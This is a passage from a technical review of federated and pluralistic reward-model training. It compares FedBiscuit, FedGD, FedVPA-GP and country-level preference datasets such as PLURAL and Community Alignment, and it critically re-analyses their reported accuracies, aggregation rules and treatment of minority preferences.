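The first test used 53 workers from the Reddit TL;DR data as clients. Auto-J, a language model built to judge answers, compared the trained models' summaries of 6,553 posts with summaries written by people. Before this training, Gemma-2B won 67.27% of the comparisons and LLaMA-2-7B won 76.79%. Afterwards the win rates were:

| Selector built from | Language model | One selector | Three clusters | Five clusters |
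|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 (0.5 billion parameters) | Gemma-2B | 86.69% | 78.45% | 73.97% |
| Qwen-2 (0.5 billion parameters) | LLaMA-2-7B | 89.63% | 83.29% | 82.04% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | Gemma-2B | 77.34% | 83.81% | 83.12% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | LLaMA-2-7B | 86.22% | 91.32% | 89.93% |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | Gemma-2B | 82.56% | 81.90% | 79.31% |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | LLaMA-2-7B | 91.87% | 90.84% | 90.54% |

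The single selector clearly beat three clusters when the selectors came from Qwen-2, and clearly lost when they came from Gemma. With LLaMA-2 selectors the two were close. Chance in the choice of test posts could explain the smallest gap, 0.66 points, but not gaps of five points or more. The table doesn't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

Wu and colleagues attribute the single selector's lead to the workers' training towards consensus, which left little for clusters to capture. The labelling records give some support for this. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority label of three workers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Combining labels would not have helped if the workers had split into two equal camps. If each person had instead made independent errors around a common answer, agreement should have risen to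 about 78%, by a rough calculation that treats all pairs as equally hard. Researchers also agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a pair, so many of their disagreements were not lasting differences in taste.

However, consensus can't explain why the winner changes from row to row, because the workers and their labels are the same throughout the table and only the models differ. When Wu and colleagues replaced the small Qwen-2 selector with one of 1.5 billion parameters, the single selector's lead over three clusters on Gemma-2B shrank from 8.2 points to 2.3.

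Another possible explanation is that FedBiscuit's selectors had too little training. Both methods ran for 500 rounds of five clients, so FedBis gave its one selector 2,500 turns of client training, while FedBiscuit gave each selector about 833 turns with three clusters and 500 with five. After the warm-up, FedBiscuit also moves a selector towards its clients' trained copies in proportion to those clients' share of all the data. Five of 53 workers hold about 9% of the data on average, so with three selectors, each moves about 3% of the distance per round. The 350 rounds after the warm-up therefore amount to roughly 11 rounds in which a selector moves the full distance. Five clusters did worse than three in every row, which is consistent with too little training.

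The panel's success with Gemma selectors doesn't show that the workers formed real groups either, because voting can reduce errors even if all clients have identical preferences. If three selectors are each wrong on 25% of pairs and their errors are independent, their majority is wrong on only 16%. Separating the effect of voting from the effect of grouping would require comparing FedBiscuit with selectors trained on random clusters, with the same amount of training for every selector, which Wu and colleagues didn't do.

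The win rate is also only an indirect measure of what the clients wanted, because Auto-J, not the workers, judged the summaries. The smallest selector produced the best version of Gemma-2B, ahead of one 14 times its size, so a high win rate does not necessarily mean that a selector predicts clients' choices well.

### The question-answering test

The second test used pairs of answers to questions on Reddit, treating the more-liked answer in each pair as the preferred one. Wu and colleagues created 200 clients by dividing the questions unevenly by topic, so one client might hold mostly cooking questions and another mostly legal ones. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's, with an adjustment for answer length.

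All the win rates were low because GPT-4 was a much stronger opponent. Gemma-2B started at 2.40% and LLaMA-2-7B at 4.80%. Each model was tested with three ways of producing the server's pairs. Three clusters beat the single selector in three of these six comparisons and lost in the other three. The largest gap was 0.55 points, and each win rate had a reported uncertainty of about 0.3 points. Gemma-2B did best with the single selector, at 4.58%, and LLaMA-2-7B did best with three clusters, at 5.63%.

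Wu and colleagues conclude that FedBiscuit is the better method for question answering, where they expect clients to differ more. The differences between the methods' results are too small to support this firmly, and the clients were not individuals with their own preferences. Each label reflects the preferences of whichever Reddit users voted on those answers. No question appears in two clients' data, so two clients can't give opposite labels to the same pair of answers. The test therefore mainly measures the effect of different prompts.

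### What equal clusters do to a minority

Suppose 60 clients have equal amounts of data, and six of them have the opposite preference from everyone else on some type of pair. Three equal clusters must contain 20 clients each, so even if all six join the same cluster, the server has to add 14 clients who disagree with them. The minority then supplies only 30% of that cluster's labels, so its selector learns to rank the majority's answer first, and all three selectors vote against the minority. IFCA could have given the six their own selector.

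A minority of 20 could fill a whole cluster, but it would still lose every such vote by two to one. More clusters would let smaller groups control a selector, but they would still lose. For example, with five clusters of 12, a group of seven could control one selector and lose by four to one.

Voting by cluster can overrule most of the clients. If answer A wins 11 to 9 in two clusters and loses 20 to 0 in the third, the panel chooses A although 38 of the 60 clients prefer B. Grouping similar people together makes such lopsided clusters more likely.

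The balancing is also based on the number of clients, regardless of how much data each has. In the summary test, one worker supplied 12,985 pairs, or 14% of the total, and at least one worker supplied a single pair. Because FedBiscuit gives more weight in training to clients with more data, a selector may mostly reflect its most prolific worker.

These problems matter less if the panel is only meant to catch bad answers than if it is meant to represent communities. Kim and colleagues later used FedBiscuit's clusters as starting points for personal models, with poor results.

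### Other ways to combine groups' judgements

A developer who wants one language model can combine communities' judgements in ways other than a majority vote. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats countries as clients and compares several ways of turning their judgements into one reward. The language model predicts how people would answer a survey question, either as a share for each option or as a ranking. Each country's preference predictor estimates its own population's answers and scores the language model's prediction by how close it is to that estimate. The prompt doesn't name a country, so the model has to give one answer for all of them.

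The server can combine the scores in four ways:

- **Average.** Every country's score counts equally.
- **Minimum.** The reward is the lowest country's score, so only the worst-served country counts.
- **Maximum.** The reward is the highest country's score, so only the best-served country counts.
- **Adaptive.** Countries that have scored poorly so far get more weight.

The adaptive reward is log[(1/N) Σ exp(α_g r_g)], where N is the number of groups and r_g is group g's score. The weights α_g are proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) and add to one, where h_g is the group's past score. If the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server uses the plain average.

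An example shows how differently the rules can behave. Imagine three groups and three possible answers:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's favourite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Minority's favourite | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The average ranks the majority's answer highest, and the minimum ranks the compromise highest. The maximum gives the majority's favourite and the minority's the same score. If the groups' past scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the adaptive rule gives the third group 91% of the weight and ranks the minority's answer highest. That group's weight falls as its record improves, so the adaptive rule balances groups over the course of training but may pass over a compromise on any particular question.

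In the 2025 experiments, many differences were very small. When the language model predicted shares and trained on one standard distance measure, the worst-served country's distance was 0.06 under the average, minimum and adaptive rules and 0.07 under the maximum. When it trained on a ranking score, the adaptive rule scored better overall than the average rule (0.61 against 0.58) but slightly worse for the worst-served country (0.45 against 0.47).

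A follow-up found larger differences. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, tested three language models on country surveys and on surveys of demographic groups in the United States. For the ranking task, the worst-served group had these scores, where 1 means that every option is in the right place:

| Groups and language model | Before reward training | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
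| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

For the worst-served group, the minimum rule was better than averaging in every row. The adaptive rule was best for countries, where it improved on averaging by up to 28%, but the minimum rule beat it for two of the three models on US groups. In half of the rows, averaging left the worst-served group with a lower score than before reward training. For US groups with Gemma and Qwen, all three rules left that group with a lower score, though sometimes only by a few thousandths.

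These scores measure agreement with the predictors, which may not accurately represent the preferences of the people in each group. The tasks also have a short list of options and a shared scale from 0 to 1, so one group's score can be compared with another's. Ordinary reward models have no shared scale. If one group's model produces score gaps twice as large as another's, it will have twice the influence on an average, and the minimum rule may pick out a group only because its model gives lower scores. A majority vote avoids this problem by using only the direction of each preference, but it leaves out how strongly a group prefers one answer. A developer could rescale the scores before combining them, but the choice of scale would determine how much each group's preferences count.

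## FedGD: one shared starting model against one model per group

A developer can fine-tune a separate reward model for each person from a starting model, instead of merging groups' judgements into one verdict. In a simulation, Kim and colleagues found that a single shared starting model, briefly fine-tuned on each person's labels, predicted that person's choices at least as well as one fine-tuned from a starting model for that person's true group. This challenges the usual assumption that people with opposite preferences need different starting models, though each person still ends up with a separate reward model.

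### Three starting models

The 40 simulated clients formed the four equal groups described earlier, with opposite preferences between elementary and PhD-level answers and between humorous and serious ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 52,000 prompts. The answers differed in level for half the prompts and in humour for the other half. Each client received 650 pairs of each kind, which makes 26,000 of each kind across the 40 clients. It therefore appears that each pair went to only one client and that clients with opposite preferences never labelled the same pair. Every pair differed on a trait the groups disagreed about, unlike in real preference data.

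The researchers trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters, Qwen2, in three ways:

- **Pooled:** one model learned from everyone's pairs, with conflicting labels in the same batch.
- **FedAvg:** one model went through 200 rounds. In each round, five clients trained their copies for 30 steps before the server averaged them.
- **True groups:** four models each learned centrally from ten clients who shared both tastes.

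Each client then fine-tuned its starting model on its own 1,200 training pairs, with another 50 pairs held out for testing.

| Starting model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| FedAvg | 50.40% | 93.45% |
| True groups | 92.20% | 91.45% |

The FedAvg model started at chance on average, but after ten steps it ranked first and was above 90% in every group. It led the true-group models by 40 of the 2,000 test pairs. When Kim and colleagues doubled the training to 400 rounds, the two methods were almost level after ten steps, at 92.45% and 92.15%. After 80 steps, the FedAvg model led by 94.70% to 91.60%.

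This comparison changes both the number of models and the training method, because the group models were trained centrally and the shared model was trained with federated learning. *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026), the lead author's doctoral dissertation, contains an earlier version of the study that separates these effects by also training each true group's model with FedAvg. These group models started ahead, but the shared model overtook them after a little fine-tuning. Kim gave each group model a quarter of the rounds to keep each client's workload the same, so the shared model had about four times as many updates, from four times as many people. That is the ordinary benefit of pooling, and it would probably shrink if every group had plenty of data and training.

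### How opposed clients improve a shared model

As in the shared-features design, clients with opposite preferences can still help one another detect how two answers differ. Kim and colleagues argue that averaging preserves what clients have learned about detecting these differences, while their opposite preferences cancel out.

A model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let v be how strongly the model detects bluntness, and u the weight it gives to bluntness, which can be positive or negative. If one answer is a unit blunter than the other, the score gap is u × v. One client always prefers the blunt answer and another always prefers the tactful one. Both start with u = 0 and v = 1, and take two steps of size 1:

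1. In the first step, one client raises u to 0.5 and the other lowers it to −0.5. Neither changes v, because while u is zero, better detection has no effect on the score.
2. In the second step, u is no longer zero, so better detection helps both clients. Both raise v to 1.19.
3. The server averages the two copies. The weight u returns to 0, but v stays at 1.19.

After five such rounds, v is 1.91. One fine-tuning step from there leads either client's model to give the preferred answer a probability of 86%, compared with 62% after one step from the original v of 1.

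Pooled training would learn nothing in this example, because the two clients' gradients on u cancel at every step and v never starts to grow. Averaging after every step has the same effect. Client drift is an error when the shared model is the finished product, but here it allows the model to learn. SCAFFOLD's correction for drift would remove most of this benefit.

*FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for linear regression when clients share a few features but weight them differently. If the clients' weights are diverse enough, FedAvg with two or more local steps learns the shared features, while a version with one step can fail to learn them no matter how many rounds it runs. The proof assumes that clients know their exact gradients. In a simulation with 40 clients, the one-step version settled at a point where small changes could not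 lower the average loss. FedAvg did not settle at such a point, but its model was the better one to fine-tune for a new client. A developer who wants a model to fine-tune should therefore not choose it by its loss before fine-tuning.

The reward models behaved similarly. FedAvg's advantage over pooled training grew as Kim and colleagues raised the number of local steps from 1 to 30, and largely disappeared when they made the learning rate ten times smaller. In the two-parameter example, steps a tenth as large would raise v by only 0.002 in the first round.

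But the pooled model did not stay neutral, even though the example suggests it would. On held-out pairs, the average gap between its two scores was about 16 points, both when it ranked the answers correctly and when it ranked them incorrectly. That implies an average loss of about 8, whereas scoring both answers in every pair equally would give 0.69. This run was far from the best possible shared model, so it is weak evidence that pooled training must produce a bad starting point. Stopping the training earlier might have helped.

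### Gradient quotient and headroom

Kim and colleagues used two measures to explain why some starting models adapt faster. One, the gradient quotient, measures how much a client's gradient changes after one training step. If g is the gradient for one parameter before the step and g′ the gradient after it, the quotient is the average of |g′/g − 1| over the parameters. A value near zero means that the slope of the loss hardly changes, so successive steps move the parameters in the same direction. The quotient was 0.10 for the FedAvg model, 0.86 for the true-group models and 1.14 for the pooled model.

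Headroom concerns a single held-out pair. It estimates how far one step on the client's training data will move the score gap towards the answer the client chose:

headroom = −η × (gradient of the score gap) · (gradient of the client's training loss)

where η is the step size. It was positive for 96% of the pairs that the FedAvg model got wrong. The model's score gaps were also small, averaging 2.3 points in the wrong direction on these pairs, so a few steps could reverse them. Ten steps corrected 92% of the errors and preserved 94% of the correct predictions. The true-group models corrected only 26% of their errors.

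Those correction rates are not directly comparable. The FedAvg model was wrong on half of all pairs, including many easy ones where its learned preferences didn't match the client's. The true-group models were wrong on only 8%, presumably the hardest. The gradient quotient has a similar problem. It divides by the original gradient, so it can be large when a model already fits the client and that gradient is small. The two measures help explain why the FedAvg model adapts quickly, but they don't show that the true-group models were poor starting points.

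### When one side outnumbers the other

Opposite preferences cancel only if the two sides have similar influence. In a second simulation, the two groups that preferred elementary answers had 15 clients each, and the two that preferred PhD-level answers had five each. After 200 rounds, the FedAvg model's accuracy was 61.80% before fine-tuning and 61.75% after ten fine-tuning steps. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 98% for one of the large groups and about 10% for one of the small ones.

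On the pairs it got wrong, the average score gap was now 27 points in the wrong direction. Headroom was still positive for 97% of these pairs, so fine-tuning moved them the right way, but ten steps corrected only 2%.

Group-balanced sampling largely solved this. In each round, the server picked one client from every group and a fifth client at random. Clients who preferred PhD-level answers then made up 45% of participants on average, up from 25%, and took part in every round. Under ordinary sampling, about 22% of rounds would have included none of them. The resulting model started at 54.95% and reached 92.35% after ten steps, with every group above 90%.

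Training plain FedAvg for 400 rounds helped almost as much, bringing it to 90.55% after ten steps and 93.80% after 80. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows training but doesn't prevent the shared model from becoming a good starting point. The longer runs used one random seed, so luck may explain part of the increase from 61.75%.

Unequal group sizes are not always a problem. In Kim's dissertation, the plain FedAvg model remained the best starting point when the four groups had 5, 15, 15 and 5 clients, arranged so that each preference still split the clients 20 to 20. The important factor is apparently the balance between the two sides of each preference, so a developer should count how many people take each side on the main types of contested pair.

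### How FedGD works

Group-balanced sampling requires knowing the groups. FedGD, short for federated learning with group debiasing, finds them first:

1. The server creates K trial models and assigns each client to one at random.
2. In each round, it samples clients evenly across the current groups, and each trains its group's trial model. The server updates the trial models and averages all the returned copies into a reference model.
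3. Every 20 rounds, each client moves to the trial model with the lowest loss on its validation pairs. The server then resets all the trial models to the reference model.
4. After half the rounds, the server fixes the groups and discards the trial models.
5. It spends the remaining rounds training one new model, again sampling evenly across groups. It averages the copies within each group and then gives every group equal weight.
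6. Each client fine-tunes this model on its own labels.

Unlike FedBiscuit, FedGD lets groups differ in size and uses them only to decide who takes part in training and how much each group counts. Starting with a new model in step 5 matters because the early groups are unreliable. In the balanced simulation, continuing from the reference model gave 87.95% after ten steps, compared with 94.55% for a new model.

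The number of groups made little difference. In the imbalanced simulation, FedGD reached 91.00% accuracy with two groups, 92.80% with three and 92.35% with four. The four groups matched the true ones exactly. Two were enough because they separated elementary from PhD-level tastes, the only preference on which clients were unevenly split. With three groups, the clients who preferred elementary answers had about two-thirds of the influence, compared with three-quarters under plain FedAvg. Accuracy was still 31 points higher, which is surprising for such a small change. The minority's regular participation may explain the gain, or the 200-round FedAvg run may have been unlucky.

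Putting someone in the wrong group also does less harm than in IFCA, because that person still gets the same starting model as everyone else and adapts it to their own labels.

### Results with real annotators

The advantage was much smaller for the 34 workers from the Reddit TL;DR data. Accuracy before and after 240 steps of fine-tuning was:

| Language model | FedAvg before | FedAvg after | FedGD before | FedGD after |
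|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 60.82% | 63.00% | 60.59% | 64.41% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 67.88% | 68.53% | 68.65% | 70.29% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 71.29% | 71.47% | 70.29% | 72.35% |

FedGD had the highest accuracy with all three models, but it led by only 24, 30 and 15 of the 1,700 test pairs. Each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, and the comparison for the smallest model used one seed. With that model, accuracy varied between workers with a standard deviation of 7 points for FedGD and 9 for FedAvg. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points with 50 test pairs per worker, so these results can't show which workers benefited.

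With Gemma, the best personal models were only one point more accurate than the FedAvg model without fine-tuning. This is unsurprising because OpenAI had trained the workers to agree.

Nobody knows whether these workers form true groups. Kim clustered them by comparing the predictions of models trained on each worker's data alone, then trained a FedAvg model for each cluster. The shared model did better than the cluster models before and after fine-tuning. But models trained on one worker's data may be too poor to reveal groups. In the later paper, the smallest model reached only 54.59% when trained this way. The clusters may have been mostly noise, so this result is stronger evidence against this clustering method than against groups themselves.

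Personalisation also brought only a small benefit in a more thorough test, *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their method gives each person a weighted mix of two shared reward functions. They train the starting weights to work well after one step of adaptation, which FedAvg does only as a side effect. They repeated each experiment 20 times with different splits of 40 Reddit TL;DR workers into known and new users. With 100 training pairs from each known worker and 50 from each new one, their method reached 68.8%, compared with 67.8% for one shared model. On PRISM, a dataset in which 1,287 people judged answers in their own conversations, the figures were 64.9% and 64.4%. Features from a newer pretrained reward model raised their method's results to 69.6% and 65.3%, but the shared model did not have those features.

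The starting point mattered here too. When Cai and colleagues fitted each person's weights without the trained starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the shared model's.

### People with few or no labels

FedGD can't personalise a model for someone who has provided no labels. In the simulations, that person would get a shared model that was right 49% to 55% of the time, while the model for their true group was right about 92% of the time. If the developer knows which community a newcomer belongs to, and members of that community largely agree, a group reward model is clearly better.

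A few labels may also be enough to choose a group model. Suppose a newcomer to the simulation labels five pairs for each of the two tastes, and each label matches the group's taste 92% of the time. A majority vote on each taste would then identify the right group 99% of the time, using ten labels. Fine-tuning needed more data, but it is unclear how much more. Ten steps would cover up to 160 pairs at the batch size used in the federated rounds. Kim and colleagues varied the number of steps but not the number of labels, so a short fine-tuning run doesn't necessarily mean a client needs few labels.

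A developer can combine the two approaches by training one shared starting model, fine-tuning a copy on each community's labels, and giving new members their community's copy. Members who later provide enough labels can fine-tune it further. Neither the paper nor the dissertation tested this arrangement, but it would keep the benefit of shared training and still give newcomers a usable model.

### FedVPA-GP: one model with a variable for each client

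Another way to avoid separate models is to give a single model information about the client. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) train one selector that receives a latent variable z, which is a list of 32 numbers inferred from a client's choices. An encoder compares the language model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers and produces a probability distribution for z. A small network then turns z into an adjustment to the selector's scores.

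The training loss penalises distributions of z that are far from an expected distribution, called the prior. When clients have few labels, this penalty can outweigh the benefit of describing each client accurately. The values of z then look alike across clients and the selector learns not to use them, a failure called posterior collapse. To counter this, FedVPA-GP makes each client's prior a mixture of other clients' distributions, with weights that the client learns. The server also sorts clients into two equal clusters and pulls the values of z in each cluster towards a different point.

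Koo and colleagues tested the method on conversations that human annotators had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. Half the clients held only helpfulness pairs, and the other half held only harmlessness pairs. The server then used the selector to train a language model that also receives z. The next table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained Gemma-2B model's answers over the original model's. FedVPL is a simpler version without the two remedies.

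| Method | Helpfulness, 10 clients | Harmlessness, 10 clients | Helpfulness, 100 clients | Harmlessness, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 51.65% | 82.45% | 43.44% | 76.05% |
| FedVPL | 66.82% | 89.15% | 53.25% | 80.42% |
| FedVPA-GP | 73.21% | 96.34% | 60.15% | 92.45% |

FedVPA-GP also outscored FedBiscuit by a wide margin when one type of client outnumbered the other four to one. For clients absent from training, it scored 63.16% on helpfulness and 91.23% on harmlessness, two to three points below its scores for clients who took part. It needed no further training for these newcomers, but it inferred z from their own preference pairs, so someone without labels would get no personalisation.

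The test provides little evidence about communities with opposite values. The two types of client judged different conversations by different criteria, and one model could satisfy both by being helpful and harmless. The judge also applied one standard for everyone, choosing the response that was "more helpful and harmless". Each evaluation used at most 30 samples, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about nine points. The smaller gaps in the table are therefore uncertain unless the researchers averaged many evaluations.

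The published formula adds the adjustment from z to the scores for options A and B, and for a fixed z this adjustment is the same whatever the two answers contain. It could therefore make a client favour whichever answer comes first, but not whichever is safer. The reported gains must come from another part of the training, or from details that the formula leaves out.

FedVPA-GP adapts a centralised method called Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Cai and colleagues tested on real people. VPL predicted 67.6% of the Reddit workers' choices and 64.3% of the choices in PRISM, slightly less than a single shared model that used no information about the individual.

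## Country data: how far nations work as preference groups

VPL and FedVPA-GP need some of a person's labels to adapt to them. A developer without those labels may still know which country the person lives in, and could offer them that country's model immediately. Nations are also the groups that matter to governments, as the government-backed versions of ChatGPT covered later show. How well a country works as a group for a reward model depends on how much its people agree with one another and differ from people elsewhere.

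### PLURAL: preference pairs from a values survey

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, into training data for 20 countries. They drew 100 respondents from each country, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. They kept 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions, those about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing.

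For each respondent and question group, a language model read the person's answers and demographic profile, then wrote five requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the answers and one that went against them. A second step expanded the replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer. This produced 205 preference pairs per person and about 20,000 per country, all in English. The researchers checked 50 pairs by hand and found 49 faithful to the survey answers, with occasional slips such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

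Each label is a language model's inference about what the respondent would prefer, based on their answers to an interviewer's more general questions. The respondents never saw these replies. The method also reproduces whatever views respondents expressed, including that men should have more right to a job than women, so developers still have to decide which of these values a model should adopt.

### What the country adapters gained

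Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 using DPO, without reward models. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each country: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of middle managers in 62 societies that scored each society on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness. An AI judge scored each model's responses on the same dimensions from 1 to 7. The error is the average distance between the model's scores and the country's.

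Compared with the original Llama model, the adapters reduced the error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Naming the user's country in the prompt reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%.

These gains don't show that countries need separate adapters, because the original model had no training on the survey data. A fair comparison would be with a single adapter trained on every country's pairs, which Agarwal and colleagues did not test. Their figures suggest that it would do well. The original model's error for India was 1.304, while the five countries' profiles differed from each other by only 0.494 on average. The model was therefore much further from India than a typical other country in the group was, so most of what the Indian adapter corrected was probably not specific to India.

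The adapters also ended up very similar, with an average distance of 0.089 between them. Because the error is an average of absolute differences, swapping in another country's adapter can raise it by no more than the distance between the two adapters. India's own adapter had an error of 0.943, so a foreign adapter at the average distance would have an error of at most 1.03, still 21% below the original model's. Training on that other country's data would have given India at least three-quarters of the gain it got from its own.

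The five adapters preserved only 18% of the distance between the real country profiles. When the researchers trained on the preferred replies alone, without DPO's comparison between replies, the figure rose to 30% after two passes through the data. The training method was therefore partly responsible for the similarity between the adapters.

Human evaluators also favoured the adapted models in two of three countries. They read pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote them, and chose the one more typical of values commonly held in their country. They chose the adapted model over the original with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. But a reward model has to predict what people themselves prefer, which can differ from what they consider typical. One evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises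 harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression, so a model that matched the national pattern would have served them worse.

### 18,000 rows against 54,000

Agarwal and colleagues also trained adapters on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected at Meta (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). For India, Community Alignment had 53,988 training rows and PLURAL had 18,096. The PLURAL paper gives these counts to rule out more data as the reason its adapters did better. The Community Alignment adapter brought a moderate gain for India and none for Brazil, where it had 32,648 rows against PLURAL's 18,157. Human evaluators preferred the PLURAL adapter to the Community Alignment one with a probability of 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil.

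The number of rows is a poor measure of how much preference data these datasets contain. In Community Alignment, people choose one answer out of four, so a single choice can produce three rows. Its 53,988 rows may therefore represent only about 18,000 choices. PLURAL's 18,096 rows come from 100 people, about 181 each, and every set of five rows restates the same survey answers in new situations.

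The datasets also differ in what their pairs contrast. Every PLURAL pair sets one value against another, and so do the test dilemmas. The researchers used only Community Alignment conversations in which people had been asked to raise a topic important to them, but even there two answers may differ mainly in style or detail. The result is consistent with the earlier point that only contested pairs reveal how communities differ. It doesn't show that survey data predict Indian users' choices better than their actual choices do, because no one in the test was asked to choose an answer for themselves.

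Another experiment compared datasets of roughly equal size. About 5,000 pairs based on invented Indian personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while 5,000 PLURAL pairs, based on real survey answers, reduced it by 18.1%. The amount of data also mattered, because the full Indian set reduced the error by 27.7%.

### Answers too alike to reveal a difference

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much they disagree. The samples are not fully representative. Among the 1,192 Indian annotators, 69% were men and 74% were under 35, and everyone needed some English to follow the instructions.

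The most important feature is that Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to write four answers representing diverse values in a single response, a method they call negatively correlated sampling. Developers usually sample several answers independently, and these tend to express similar values. The researchers measured this with two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Only 15% of sets of four independently sampled answers to everyday prompts included a traditional answer, and only 30% included a survival-oriented one. With negatively correlated sampling, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

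To see how much this matters for training, the researchers used the prompts from PRISM, the conversation dataset on which Cai and colleagues found little benefit from personalisation. An AI judge labelled the answers according to one chosen value, and they trained models on its labels. The table shows how often the same judge found that a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model expressed the value better than the original model. A score of 50% means no change.

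| Value the judge favoured | Independent answers from one model | Answers from 21 models | Diverse answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The judge always applied the same value, yet training on independent answers mostly failed to teach it. So if country reward models do no better than a global one, the reason may only be that the annotators had nothing to disagree about. In the earlier example, a community needed 16 labels on a type of contested pair before a separate estimate was worthwhile. Getting those labels takes about 107 comparisons if 15% of them offer the relevant contrast, and about 27 if 60% do.

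### Differences within and between countries

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers. For most prompts, two of the answers represented opposite ends of a value dimension and a third balanced them. The fourth was Llama's ordinary answer.

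These choices included the contrast that independent sampling tends to miss, but the spread of people's scores was still similar in all five countries, and the two value dimensions did not explain differences between countries. People varied widely within each country, and a substantial share fell into each combination of traditional or secular-rational values with survival or self-expression values. A developer who trained one model per country on these dimensions would have produced five similar models, and most of the disagreement would have remained between people sharing a model.

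The scores exclude cases where someone picked Llama's ordinary answer, and the countries differed in how often people did so. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. If the countries are weighted equally, nationality explains about 3% of the variance in this choice, and the rest comes from differences between people, differences between prompts, and chance. A developer who knew each country's rate could predict correctly 57% of the time whether someone would pick the ordinary answer, compared with 51% using the overall rate. That gain is useful, but it could come from differences in style or translation as well as values.

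Countries look more distinct in people's direct answers to questions about values than in the generated preference pairs. A simple classifier picked the right country out of five 89.4% of the time from one person's answers to PLURAL's 41 question groups, and 78.0% of the time from the preference pairs. This is weaker evidence of agreement within countries than it seems, because many small differences can together reveal a person's nationality even if compatriots disagree about almost every question. Suppose two countries' averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 41 unrelated questions. Nationality then explains about 2% of the variance on any one question, and guessing someone's country from that answer succeeds only 56% of the time. Using all 41 answers raises that to 83%.

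The difference in topic may explain much of the contrast between the two studies. Inglehart and Welzel derived their dimensions from questions about topics like God, abortion and national pride, while the 60 prompts concerned ordinary chatbot tasks. A country's reward model might therefore help with questions about religion or family but not with a request for a packing list.

Language models' estimates of these differences are unreliable. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey results for 150 scenarios. After correction for sampling noise, the standard deviation between societies was only 47% to 54% as large in the estimates as in the survey averages. The sample-size crossover depends on the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so a developer relying on such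 estimates would think a country needed about four times as many labels as it does. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that when models stood in for respondents to the European Social Survey, their answers reflected assumptions about the country rather than individual attitudes, so they would make compatriots look more alike than they are.

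### PRISM and the number of people

PRISM covers 75 countries, but more than 40% of its roughly 1,500 participants come from the United States or Britain. It has nine people each from India and Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. Agarwal and colleagues therefore left PRISM out of their comparison.

The number of people limits what a country sample can show, however many labels each person gives. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a country's average score gap on one type of contested pair. With P people who each label n such pairs, the variance of the estimate is roughly

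(variance within the country + 4/n) / P

A separate estimate of a country's average becomes worthwhile when its sampling variance falls below the variance between countries. Suppose personal score gaps have a standard deviation of 1 within a country. If the countries' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, reaching that point takes about 20 people with one relevant label each, or four people with unlimited labels. If the averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2, it takes 125 people with one label each, or 25 with unlimited labels.

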